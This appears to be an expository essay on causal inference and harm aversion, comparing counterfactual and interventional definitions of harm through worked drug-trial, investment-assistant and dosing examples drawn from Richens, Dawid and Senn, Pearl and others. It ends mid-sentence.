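# Does harm aversion need untestable counterfactuals, or can it rest on interventional quantities?

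## Interventional and counterfactual quantities, and the idea of harm

Harm aversion means giving more weight to the harm a decision does to people than to an equal amount of benefit. Medicine has a version of it in the maxim "first, do no harm", and several groups of researchers have tried to build it into algorithms that choose treatments or act on a person's behalf. As most people understand it, harming a patient means leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been. But nobody ever sees how she would otherwise have been, because she either took the drug or did not.

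Researchers disagree about what follows from this. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proved that an agent whose objective scores only what actually happens will choose needlessly harmful actions in some environments. They conclude that a safe agent has to reason about what would have happened. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, hold that no experiment can establish claims about what would have happened, and that fewer patients will recover if doctors base decisions on them. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe a different notion of harm that a randomized trial can measure. The argument relies on a few ideas from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions.

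### Three kinds of question

Suppose a patient either takes a drug (action 1) or doesn't (action 0), and then survives or dies. She has two potential outcomes, both fixed before the decision. Y_1 is her outcome if she takes the drug, and Y_0 is her outcome if she doesn't. Jerzy Neyman introduced this idea in 1923, and Donald Rubin revived it in 1974. With survival coded as 1 and death as 0, the drug's effect on her is Y_1 − Y_0, which is +1 if the drug saves her, −1 if it kills her, and 0 if it makes no difference. If she takes the drug, we can observe Y_1 but never Y_0. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) follows Paul Holland in calling this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

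De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, uses aspirin to illustrate three levels of causal question. "What share of the people who take aspirin recover?" is an observational question. A survey can answer it, but people who choose to take aspirin may differ from people who don't, so the answer mixes the drug's effect with those differences. "What share of people would recover if we gave them aspirin?" is an interventional question, which a randomized trial can answer because the experimenter assigns the tablets at random. "Would Alice, who took nothing, have recovered if she had taken aspirin?" is a counterfactual question about one particular person. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these levels as the rungs of a ladder, usually described as seeing, doing and imagining (*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, 2026).

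An interventional quantity can be computed from the outcome distributions under each action taken separately. Examples are the survival rate with a drug, the survival rate without it, and the difference between them. That difference is the average treatment effect (ATE), the mean of Y_1 minus the mean of Y_0, where Y_1 and Y_0 are a patient's outcomes with and without the drug. A counterfactual quantity depends on the joint distribution of Y_1 and Y_0, which describes how the two outcomes are related in the same person. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the example of patients who went untreated and died, and the share of them who would have lived with the drug. The formula for that share involves the same patient's outcomes both with and without treatment, but the notation for trial results can represent only one of those outcomes at a time.

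### One drug, two models

Suppose half of the patients with a dangerous disease survive if they take a drug, and half survive if they don't. The drug may have no effect on anyone (the inert model). Or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have lived (the split model).

A structural causal model turns each of these stories into equations. In Richens and colleagues' definition, the model has observable variables, background variables that represent everything unmeasured, and a probability distribution over the background variables. A function for each observable variable determines its value from its direct causes and its own background variable, so all the randomness comes from the background variables. The drug example needs only one background variable, E, a coin flip that comes out 0 or 1 for each patient before treatment begins. In the inert model,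 the equation for survival is Y = E, whatever the treatment. In the split model, it is Y = E for a treated patient and Y = 1 − E for an untreated one.

To represent an intervention, we replace the equation for the treatment with a constant. To answer a counterfactual question, we do the same while holding the background fixed. Suppose a patient took the drug and died, which in both models means that her E is 0. If we then set the treatment to "none" and keep E at 0, the inert model gives Y = 0, so she would have died anyway, while the split model gives Y = 1, so the drug killed her.

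Solving the equations for both values of E sorts all the patients into types:

| Type of patient | With the drug (Y_1) | Without it (Y_0) | Share, inert model | Share, split model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by the drug | survives | dies | 0 | 0.5 |
| Killed by the drug | dies | survives | 0 | 0.5 |
| Survives either way | survives | survives | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dies either way | dies | dies | 0.5 | 0 |

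Both columns of shares give 50% survival with the drug and 50% without. A larger or repeated trial would still give only these two survival rates, because each patient appears under only one action. Examining individual patients afterwards does not help, because a treated survivor looks the same in both models. Yet the share of patients the drug kills is 0 in the inert model and 0.5 in the split model.

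Models in between also fit the trial. If Y_1 and Y_0 were statistically independent, each row of the table would hold a quarter of the patients, and the trial would still come out at 50% and 50%. The joint distribution of the potential outcomes is called their coupling, and experiments on the actions do not determine it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the same puzzle for a website test. Half of the users click under the old design and half under the new, perhaps because the change affected nobody, or perhaps because it led half of them to start clicking and the other half to stop. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), use a less extreme drug example, in which 10% of patients die in both arms of the trial. The drug either does nothing or saves 10% and kills another 10%. A policy maker might treat these cases as equivalent, they remark, but the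 first drug is useless and safe, while people could fairly call the second both dangerous and life-saving.

The coin E may, however, be correlated with something measurable. If every patient with E = 0 carries a gene that a laboratory can detect, and no other patient does, researchers can report results for carriers separately. Under the split model, they would find that the drug kills every carrier and saves everybody else. So the inert and split models agree on all trials only while nobody can measure anything correlated with E. In practice doctors can usually measure some of these correlates, but hardly ever all of them.

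The problem also arises with outcomes less stark than survival. De Lara describes a hypothetical trial of doses from 0 to 10 in which the average health score at dose t is 10 sin(πt/14), with random scatter around it. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, which is 2.8 points below that dose's average of about 7.8. The average at dose 6 is about 9.7, so the higher dose adds roughly 1.9 points on average. Two of De Lara's models give the same distribution of scores at every dose but different scores for Alice at dose 6. In one, patients keep their rank, so she would again have been 2.8 points below average, at 6.9. In the other, the ranks reverse above dose 5, so she would have scored 12.6.

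### Benefit, harm and the average

Write P(B) for the share of patients whom the drug saves and P(H) for the share whom it makes worse off, which here means kills. The patients who survive with the drug are those it saves plus those who survive either way. The patients who survive without it are those it would have killed plus, again, those who survive either way. In symbols:

P(Y_1 = 1) = P(B) + P(survives either way)

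P(Y_0 = 1) = P(H) + P(survives either way)

Subtract the lower line from the upper one, and the people who survive either way drop out:

ATE = P(B) − P(H)

Sarvet and Stensrud credit this identity to Sander Greenland and James Robins, who published it in 1986. It holds for any outcome with two values, and it explains why the trial in the example is so uninformative. An average effect of zero could mean that the treatment affects no one (0 − 0) or that it helps half the people and harms the other half (0.5 − 0.5).

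The table's four shares must add up to 1, so three of them can vary freely, but a trial supplies only two survival rates. That leaves one free quantity, which Dawid and Senn call a "slack variable". If P(B) and P(H) rise by the same amount, and each of the two groups unaffected by the drug shrinks by that amount, both survival rates stay the same. In the example, this can continue until the unaffected groups are empty, at P(H) = 0.5. The trial data therefore identify the ATE, meaning that they fix it to one value, but they only bound P(H) to an interval, here from 0 to 0.5. According to Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, even complete knowledge of the observational and interventional distributions does not in general determine counterfactual quantities.

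In exceptional cases, P(H) can be determined without further assumptions. For example, if nobody survives the disease untreated, the drug cannot kill anyone who would have lived, so P(H) is 0. In other cases, a treatment can have a good average effect and still cause a great deal of individual loss. Kallus therefore says that a change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

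### Worse off than otherwise

Saying that the drug in the split model harms half of its patients, and not just that it fails to raise survival, requires a theory of harm. The theory used here is the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Richens and colleagues describe this as the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy and build their mathematics on it. Harm in this sense is a counterfactual quantity because it compares two outcomes for the same person.

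The definition needs a default action, the action that serves as the baseline for harm and benefit, because the agent could have acted in several other ways. A doctor who does not prescribe a new drug might prescribe the old one, prescribe a placebo, or send the patient home. Suppose that the old drug would have cured the patient, the new one leaves her with a limp, and without treatment she would have died. The new drug benefits her compared with no treatment but harms her compared with the old drug. Richens and colleagues suggest using the placebo as the default when assessing what a medicine does, and standard clinical practice when assessing whether a doctor was negligent.

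People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the baseline. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), which defines harm using a default level of utility, describes a hospital whose software reads brain scans better overall than human doctors do. The software misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. Her family and the hospital agree that a doctor would probably have found it. The family compares her death with the outcome she would have had if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital says that using the software was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are a fair comparison.

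The baseline also determines whether an omission counts as harm. An agent that takes the default action does no harm by definition, because its outcome is the baseline outcome. If the default is "no treatment", a doctor who withholds a life-saving drug has failed to benefit the patient but has not harmed her. A closely related proposal has the same asymmetry, and Sarvet and Stensrud object to it. They point out that withholding a drug from someone it would kill and giving it to someone it would save each preserve one life, and on the face of it deserve equal credit.

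Beckers and colleagues survey rival philosophical accounts of harm. On causal accounts, an event harms someone by causing a state that is bad for them. On contrastive accounts, it must cause that state rather than a better one. Ben Bradley would abandon the concept of harm altogether because he thinks it is a jumble that no definition can fix.

### What harm aversion adds to expected utility

In standard decision theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the drug has an expected utility of 0.5 in both the inert model and the split model, and so does leaving the patients untreated. Richens and colleagues generalize the identity for the ATE by proving that, for any utility function, the expected utility of an action minus that of the default action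 equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Adding the same amount to both the benefit and the harm leaves this difference unchanged. An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore willing to kill one more patient for each extra patient it saves.

The proposed remedy is harm-penalized utility, which is utility minus λ times counterfactual harm, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. Counterfactual harm is the expected loss to people who would have done better under the default action, and other people's gains do not offset it. The agent requires 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm. At λ = 0 it maximizes plain expected utility, and at λ = 1 it requires two units of benefit for each unit of harm.

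For the drug in the split model, the score falls to 0.5 − 0.5λ, so an agent with any harm aversion leaves the patients untreated. That seems easy to accept, since the drug doesn't raise survival on average. A better drug might save 30% of patients and kill 20%, raising survival from 50% to 60%. Its score would be 0.6 − 0.2λ, against 0.5 for no treatment, so an agent with λ above 0.5 would refuse it even though it would leave ten more people alive out of every hundred. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how a rule with that result could be ethical. A defender would reply that the twenty people the drug kills are not interchangeable with the thirty it saves.

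A second drug could have the same survival rates but a different coupling, so that it saves 10% and kills nobody. Its score is 0.6 for every λ, so even the most harm-averse agent will prescribe it. The trial reports for the two drugs are identical. A harm-averse choice can therefore depend on a number that the trial does not supply, and most of the disagreement is about whether it should.

Sarvet and Stensrud define harm in a way that doesn't need untestable counterfactuals. An action does interventionist harm when its expected utility is lower than that of the comparison, among patients who share the features a doctor can use. Neither of the two improved drugs does interventionist harm, because both increase survival.

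### From 2000 to the present dispute

Both sides of the argument draw on work published in 2000. The statistician Philip Dawid published a critique of counterfactuals that year. De Lara reports that he called them "metaphysical" and urged his colleagues to confine causal analysis to interventions. In *Probabilities of Causation*, published the same year, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the tightest limits that trials and observational records together can place on quantities such as P(B).

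In 2022 the focus shifted from analysing causes to making decisions. Richens and colleagues put counterfactual harm into the objective of an artificial agent, and Mueller and Pearl proposed judging treatments by P(B) and P(H). Dawid and Senn replied in 2023 that Pearl and his collaborators' approach was "dangerously misguided". The debate has since moved to whether preferences based on counterfactuals are consistent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raised doubts in 2025, as did Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud in 2026. Koch and colleagues answered them in August 2026 with a set of axioms, and thanked all six critics for helpful discussions.

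## The case for defining harm by counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues open their paper with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Doctors have two treatments, and each raises survival to 80%. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, even though a trial would show the same survival rate for both, and they think the doctors are right.

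### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Their model of the example has three background factors, each independent of the others. Half of the patients are robust, which means that they recover without treatment. Forty percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient who gets nothing survives if she is robust. On treatment 1 she survives if she is robust or not resistant, and on treatment 2 she survives if she is not allergic. These factors split every hundred patients into eight groups:

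| Robust | Resistant to 1 | Allergic to 2 | Patients per 100 | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | survives | survives | dies |
| yes | yes | no | 16 | survives | survives | survives |
| yes | no | yes | 6 | survives | survives | dies |
| yes | no | no | 24 | survives | survives | survives |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | dies | dies | dies |
| no | yes | no | 16 | dies | dies | survives |
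| no | no | yes | 6 | dies | survives | dies |
| no | no | no | 24 | dies | survives | survives |

Both treatment columns add up to 80 survivors. To find the harm, look for patients who survive with no treatment and die with it. Treatment 1 has none, because a robust patient survives on it whether or not she is resistant. Treatment 2 has ten, the patients who are both robust and allergic. Writing Y_0, Y_1 and Y_2 for a patient's outcome under no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2:

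P(Y_0 = 1, Y_1 = 0) = 0

P(Y_0 = 1, Y_2 = 0) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Treatment 2 kills twenty patients in a hundred. But ten of them would have died of the disease anyway, so on the comparative account of harm only the other ten are worse off for taking it.

The moral argument starts from the causes of death. Twenty patients die with either treatment, but with treatment 1 they die of a disease the doctor tried and failed to cure, while with treatment 2 they die of the treatment itself. Richens and colleagues think these deaths differ ethically, and a count of survivors would not show the difference. They take "first, do no harm" to mean that a doctor's duty not to harm her patients comes before her duty to benefit them. They also point out that a legal claim of negligence must establish significant harm, which takes more than a bad outcome.

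They cite no survey of doctors, so their claim about what doctors prefer relies on the reader's agreement, though it is easy to agree with. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm differently in *Quantifying Harm* but still accept that doctors favour treatment 1 because it causes less harm.

The complaint that harm aversion leads to more deaths also doesn't apply to this example. Out of a hundred patients, treatment 2 saves 40 who would have died of the disease, and treatment 1 saves 30. But treatment 2 also kills ten who would have lived, so the same number survive under either treatment.

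In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl argue from the patient's point of view. They suppose that the drug from section 1, which either affects nobody or saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%, also relieves pain for a while. If it has no effect on survival, everybody in pain will want it. If it saves some and kills others, they expect people with mild pain to refuse it and people in agony to take it. A critic can reply that the patient's chance of surviving is 90% in every case, so somebody who cares only about surviving and being free of pain has no reason to treat the two possibilities differently.

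Their other reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that a patient may have private grounds for thinking the drug would not kill her, such as a close relative who took it and recovered. That belief could settle her decision if the drug kills one person in ten, but it does not help her if the drug affects nobody's survival. So P(H) is useful to her even if she gives harm no extra weight.

### Measuring harm and benefit

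Richens and colleagues turn the comparative account into a formula. Let a be the action taken, ā the default action, x the context (such as the patient's medical history) and y the outcome that occurred. U is the utility of the person affected, who need not be the agent. The counterfactual harm is

h(a, x, y) = E[ max{0, U(ā, x, Y_ā) − U(a, x, y)} | a, x, y ]

and the counterfactual benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Y_ā is the outcome that the same person would have had under the default action. The "max" keeps only the cases in which she would have done better. E averages over whatever remains unknown about her once we have seen what happened.

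Suppose a patient dies on treatment 2, and the default is no treatment. We can infer from her death that she was allergic, but not whether she was robust, so there is a 50% chance that she would have lived without treatment. The harm is therefore 0.5. Before treatment, a doctor also has to average over the possible outcomes. Twenty percent of patients die, with an average harm of 0.5, and the rest suffer no harm, so the expected harm is 0.1, the same value we read off the table.

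The choice of default can change these numbers a lot. With no treatment as the default, leaving a patient untreated does no harm. But if clinical guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor neglects to give it, the natural default is treatment 1. Thirty in a hundred patients would die without it but survive with it, so the expected harm of the neglect is 0.3. If the patient has died, the expected harm is 0.6, because treatment 1 would have saved 30 of the 50 who die untreated.

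The proof that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility takes a few lines. Let u be a person's utility under the action and v her utility under the default. One of the differences u − v and v − u is negative unless both are zero, so the "max" removes it, and

max{0, u − v} − max{0, v − u} = u − v

whatever the two numbers are. Average both sides over everybody in the same context. The left side becomes expected benefit minus expected harm. The right side becomes the average of u minus the average of v, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. This gives the decomposition theorem:

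E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

Each term on the right depends on how the potential outcomes are coupled, but their difference does not. The difference is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. Both equal 0.3, the rise in survival from 50% to 80%.

Harm-penalized utility, which a harm-averse agent maximizes instead of U, puts the extra weight λ on the harm term:

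V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

Taking the average and substituting the theorem gives

E[V | a, x] = E[U | ā, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) E[h | a, x]

So the agent prefers an action to the default exactly when the expected benefit is more than 1 + λ times the expected harm. Mueller and Pearl never state their proposal for medicine as an explicit rule, but Beckers and colleagues note that it seems to amount to the same rule, with P(B) and P(H) in place of expected benefit and harm.

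Treatment 1 scores 0.8 for every λ, and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive harm aversion chooses treatment 1. If a hospital has only treatment 2, the alternative is to leave patients untreated, which scores 0.5. An agent with λ above 3 would then withhold the treatment, and thirty more patients in every hundred would die. Someone has to choose λ, which sets how much benefit is needed to outweigh a given harm. An absolute duty to avoid harm would need an infinite λ, and an agent with that duty would never give a treatment that might kill a patient who would otherwise have lived.

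### Why aversion to risk is not enough

Richens and colleagues use an investment example to show that an ordinary penalty on risk, which doesn't require counterfactuals, can fail to give the same protection as a penalty on harm. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that follows a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment, and therefore her return, by any number K from 0 to 20. It can also make a trade that adds $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone (K = 1).

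An assistant that maximizes the expected return chooses K = 20. This raises Alice's expected return to $2,000, but if the market would have cost her $100, she now loses $2,000.

The standard remedy in portfolio theory is to subtract a penalty proportional to the variance of the return. Call the size of the penalty β. The variance of Alice's return is 100², or 10,000, and multiplying the investment by K multiplies the variance by K². The options then score as follows:

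- Multiplying by K scores 100K − 10,000βK². The best K is 1/(200β), as long as that is no more than 20, and its score is 1/(4β).
- The $10 trade scores 110 − 10,000β.
- Cancelling scores 80, because a certain payment has no variance.

The trade beats cancelling only if β is below 0.003, but for every β in that range, some multiple of the investment beats the trade. At β = 0.003, the trade and cancelling both score 80, while multiplying the investment by about 1.67 scores 83.3. Above β = 0.003125, cancelling scores highest. So the assistant never takes the free $10, whatever its risk aversion. It also behaves oddly near β = 0.003125, where a slight increase in risk aversion moves it from enlarging Alice's investment by 60% to taking all her money out of the market.

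The trade fails because the penalty applies to the total variance of the return. Alice accepted almost all of that variance when she invested, and the trade adds none. An assistant with this objective cannot separate the losses it causes from the losses that would have happened anyway, so it will cancel a profitable investment to spare Alice a risk she chose to take.

A harm-averse assistant compares each option with what the untouched investment would have paid. The $10 trade always leaves Alice better off, so it does no harm and scores 110 for every λ. Multiplying the investment by more than 1 hurts her only when the return is negative. Averaged over all cases, negative returns cost her $8.33, and multiplying by K adds K − 1 times that amount, which comes to $158 for K = 20. Cancelling hurts her whenever the market would have paid more than $80. Its expected harm is $50.70, so it always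 scores below the trade. (Sign errors in the paper's appendix make cancelling or shrinking the investment look less harmful than it is, but the corrected figures only strengthen the conclusion.)

For λ above about 11.9, the harm-averse assistant makes the trade. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, because the expected benefit of about $2,058 outweighs the $158 of harm. Most people would call that reckless with someone's savings. Harm aversion doesn't replace risk aversion, and someone like Alice might well want an assistant with both.

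Richens and colleagues concede that a designer who knew about the trade in advance could add a bonus for it to the objective. But they argue that this fix would not carry over to new environments, and they support the argument with theorems about every objective of this kind.

### What the $10 trade assumes

The trade has zero harm because we assume that the market would fluctuate the same way with or without it, so the trade adds $10 to *whatever Alice would have received*. This assumption specifies the coupling between the actual and counterfactual worlds. Outcome statistics alone would give only the mean return, which is $100 without the trade and $110 with it, and the standard deviation, which is $100 in each case.

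Richens and colleagues do not work out what happens if the fluctuations are independent, but their definition gives the answer. The difference between the return with the trade and the return without it then has a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 100²), about $141.40. It is negative 47% of the time. The expected harm of a bell-shaped difference with mean m and standard deviation s is

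s φ(m/s) − m Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Putting in 10 and 141.4 gives 56.28 − 4.72, or $51.56. The same trade, with the same distribution of returns, has gone from harmless to slightly worse than cancelling:

| Option | Average return | Expected harm, same fluctuation | Expected harm, independent fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|
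| Leave it alone | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $158 | $184 |
| Make the $10 trade | $110 | $0 | $51.56 |
| Cancel | $80 | $50.70 | $50.70 |

Under independence, the harm-averse assistant never makes the trade either. The trade scores 110 − 51.56λ, which beats leaving the investment alone only if λ is below about 0.19. An assistant with so little harm aversion would multiply the investment by 20 instead.

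In Alice's case, there is good reason to believe that the market would fluctuate the same way with or without the trade, because we know how the trade works: it is small and pays a fixed $10, so it does not move the rest of the market. The example therefore makes a sound case for counterfactual harm when somebody understands the mechanism, but in medicine the mechanism is often less well understood.

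### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues also try their method on a real drug, the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They take a model that Alessio Crippa and Nicola Orsini fitted in a 2016 meta-analysis of randomized trials. It predicts how much a patient's score on a standard scale of psychotic symptoms improves at a daily dose of a milligrams:

improvement = θ_1 a + θ_2 f(a) + ε

The function f is smooth and nonlinear, and ε is noise that does not depend on the dose. The coefficient θ_1 averages 0.937 and θ_2 averages −1.156, so the improvement grows with the dose at first, then levels off and falls. Both coefficients vary randomly, with variances of 0.03 and 0.10, and in the causal model this variation represents differences in how patients respond. Utility is the improvement, and the default is a dose of zero.

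The average improvement peaks at 19.3 mg a day, the dose an agent with λ = 0 prescribes. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues consider such a large λ appropriate here because medicine demands a high ratio of benefit to harm. They report that a lower dose can remove 90% of the harm while reducing the treatment effect by only 2%. With their parameters, that dose is about 16.4 mg. At 17.3 mg, the harm is about 78% lower and the effect about 1% lower.

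The harm falls so steeply because, near the top of the curve, lowering the dose hardly changes the average improvement but narrows the spread between patients. At 19.3 mg, the average improvement is 10.4 points, and variation in response gives it a standard deviation of about 4.0. A patient ends up worse off than with no drug only if her response is more than 2.6 standard deviations below average, which happens to about one patient in 230. At 16.4 mg, the average is 10.2 points and the standard deviation about 3.2, so the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations below average, and only about one patient in 1,500 falls below it.

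The quantities are smaller than the percentages suggest. By the same formula, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of 10.4. It takes a λ of 100 for a harm this small to matter. Still, the example supports the idea that when two doses work almost equally well on average, a doctor gives up little benefit by choosing the one that fewer patients react badly to.

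All these figures assume that a patient's ε is the same with or without the drug. It then cancels when we compare her two outcomes, so the drug can harm her only if she responds unusually badly to it. If ε took a fresh value in the counterfactual world, its variance would count twice. With a standard deviation of 15 points, chosen purely for illustration, the expected harm would be about 4.4 points at both 16.4 mg and 19.3 mg, and the argument for the lower dose would disappear. Full independence is probably too pessimistic, since a patient who is improving for other reasons is likely to improve with or without the drug. But trials that give each patient one dose cannot show how much of ε carries over, and the 90% reduction requires that all of it does.

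### A rival definition of harm

In some cases, which philosophers call pre-emption, a person seems to have been harmed even though they would have been no better off otherwise. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob loses his clubs either way, so if we simply compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, Alice did him no harm. The ten patients in a hundred who die of an allergy to treatment 2, but would otherwise have died of the disease, are in the same position as Bob.

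Richens and colleagues deal with pre-emption by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. To find the direct harm of Alice's theft, they imagine that she leaves the clubs alone and that Eve still steals nothing, as actually happened. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him. But if a torturer is about to kill a captive slowly and a distant rifleman shoots the captive first to spare him, they prefer the ordinary comparison with what would have happened without the shot, in which the shot does no harm. They give a version of the robbery that has the same causal equations as the shooting, and conclude that "did she harm him?" can stand for more than one question. Beckers and colleagues reply that this gives the modeller too much freedom to get the answer she wants, and they ask for a principled way to choose the paths.

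Their own definition, developed in a pair of papers, has two conditions. First, the action must have caused the outcome, in the sense of "actual causation" that Joseph Halpern worked out for causal models. Roughly, an action causes an outcome if a different action would have led to a different outcome while some other facts stayed as they actually were. Alice's theft passes this test because Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had left them alone and Eve had still stolen nothing. Second, the person's utility must be below a default, a level that she could reasonably expect. This condition separates harming someone from failing to benefit him. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who counts on tips, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects one. The default differs between the two cases, although the causes and payoffs are the same.

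Beckers and colleagues measure harm by subtracting the utility of what happened from the default utility or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. If there are several alternatives, they use the one that gives the largest harm. The choice of default can reverse a decision. Suppose a patient must choose between a medicine that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, and an operation that will probably cure her but might kill her. If she regards full health as the default, the medicine harms her by leaving her short of it, and the operation has the lower expected harm as long as the risk of death is small. If she has lived with the medicine for years and 0.5 has become her default, the medicine does no harm, and avoiding the operation minimizes harm.

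Holding facts fixed can also produce verdicts that few people would accept. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a different sniper shoots him because the officer didn't, so the soldier would have been shot either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper never fired, the rescue would have succeeded, so by this definition the officer harmed the soldier.

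The two groups disagree mainly over what to compare an action with. Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with one default action, no treatment, and find that treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every available alternative, take being cured as the default utility, and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% are patients who die on treatment 1 and would have lived on treatment 2. The 20% are all the patients who die of the allergy, including those the disease would have killed. Beckers and colleagues consider no treatment a bad baseline because, by that measure, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. By their own method, leaving everyone untreated would harm 46% of patients, which makes it by far the worst option. Richens and colleagues answer that we normally call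 a drug harmful if it leaves people worse off than no drug would, and merely less effective if another drug would have worked better. In their view, using a default as a point of comparison does not imply that the default action is morally acceptable.

Moving from one definition to the other does not remove the need for untestable counterfactuals. The 16% depends on how often the same patient would die on treatment 1 and survive on treatment 2, and it assumes that resistance to one treatment and allergy to the other are independent. The figure would be zero if the two treatments failed in exactly the same patients, and 20% if they never failed in the same patient. Both treatments would have an 80% survival rate in either case.

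## The case for judging by interventional outcomes alone

Treatments 1 and 2 each leave 80 of every 100 patients alive, so they are equally good under the decision rule that Dawid and Senn defend, even though treatment 2 kills ten patients who would have lived without it. Dawid and Senn think that a doctor who tries to improve on this rule by reasoning about what would have happened otherwise will lose patients she could have saved.

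### What a doctor needs to know

In the 2025 version of their paper, Dawid and Senn start with a doctor treating a single patient. The doctor knows some facts about the patient, such as her age and test results, and has good data on how similar patients fared with and without a treatment. If their recovery rate is p with the treatment and q without it, the doctor should treat when p is larger than q. For an outcome such as length of survival, the doctor assigns a utility to each possible length and compares the average utility with and without the treatment.

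In the main example, the recovery rate is 49% with treatment (p) and 21% without it (q). A doctor with many such patients should treat them all, and 49% will recover. No other policy based on the same information does better, because leaving a patient untreated lowers his chance of recovery from 49% to 21%.

She can use the same reasoning when doses are scarce. The expected number of recoveries is the sum of q over all her patients, plus the sum of p − q over the patients she treats. She can't change the first sum, so she gives the doses to the patients with the largest p − q.

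The doctor can also manage with rough knowledge. Trials recruit unusual patients, so their recovery rates rarely apply exactly to her patient. But to decide about one patient she needs only the sign of p − q, and Dawid and Senn think it can be reasonable to trust the sign of a trial's result even when its size doesn't apply to her patient. A harm-averse doctor needs to know much more, because her decision depends on how large P(B) and P(H) are relative to each other.

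### Why the outcome of the untaken action drops out

Suppose a laboratory loses a patient's blood test. The doctor knows the recovery rate for each possible result, but not which result this patient had. If she averages those rates, weighting each by how common its result is, she gets the recovery rate among all patients. She already had that rate, so she learns nothing by guessing the result.

Dawid and Senn apply this reasoning to a patient's two potential outcomes. If the pair exists at all, it is like a blood test that nobody can ever run. With recovery rates of 49% and 21%, the data allow anything between these two extremes:

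| Type of patient | Per 100, if the treatment harms nobody | Per 100, if it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with treatment | 28 | 49 |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 21 |
| Recovers either way | 21 | 0 |
| Never recovers | 51 | 30 |

In both columns, 49 patients recover if the doctor treats everybody and 21 recover if she treats nobody. Whatever types she imagines, averaging over them still gives p and q. The exception is a disease that doctors understand well enough to predict both outcomes for each patient. Then p and q are 0 or 1, and a doctor who follows the ordinary rule already treats exactly the people who will benefit.

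This argument is sound if the doctor wants as many patients as possible to recover. If she instead maximizes harm-penalized utility, averaging over the types gives p − λP(H), which still depends on P(H). The treatment scores 0.49 in one column of the table and 0.49 − 0.21λ in the other. So Dawid and Senn have shown that P(H) can't help a doctor cure more people, but they need a further argument to show that she shouldn't care about it for its own sake.

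### "Dangerously misguided"

Dawid and Senn also criticize Mueller and Pearl's approach. They doubt that potential outcomes are real and that the conditions for measuring P(B) and P(H) ever hold in practice. They say that even if a doctor knew both numbers, it is far from clear how she should use them. The criticism they call "the simplest, but most incisive" is ethical. Their own rule produces the most recoveries, so whenever another rule leads to a different decision, fewer patients recover.

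Dawid and Senn illustrate this with data that Mueller and Pearl invented for a group of men. The recovery rates are again 49% with treatment and 21% without, and records of men who chose for themselves happen to fix P(B) at 0.49 and P(H) at 0.21. Suppose a doctor demands three times as much benefit as harm, which means λ = 2. Three times P(H) is 0.63, which exceeds P(B), so she treats nobody and 21% of the men recover. (Dawid and Senn swap the two probabilities here, but the decision is the same.) They chose the factor of three themselves. With a factor of two, the doctor would need P(B) to exceed only 0.42 and would treat everyone.

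A third policy, asking each man what he wants and doing it, does better than either of these. In the invented data, men who would choose the treatment never recover without it, and men who would refuse it never recover with it. Under this policy, 70% of the men recover. Dawid and Senn conclude more generally that when records of this kind fix P(B) and P(H) exactly, it is because a patient's own preference predicts with certainty what at least one of the options would do to him. The doctor would do better to find out that preference than to weigh P(B) against P(H).

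### Harm that a trial can detect

The idea of interventionist harm, which comes from Sarvet and Stensrud, fits this way of deciding. In symbols, a treatment does a patient this kind of harm if

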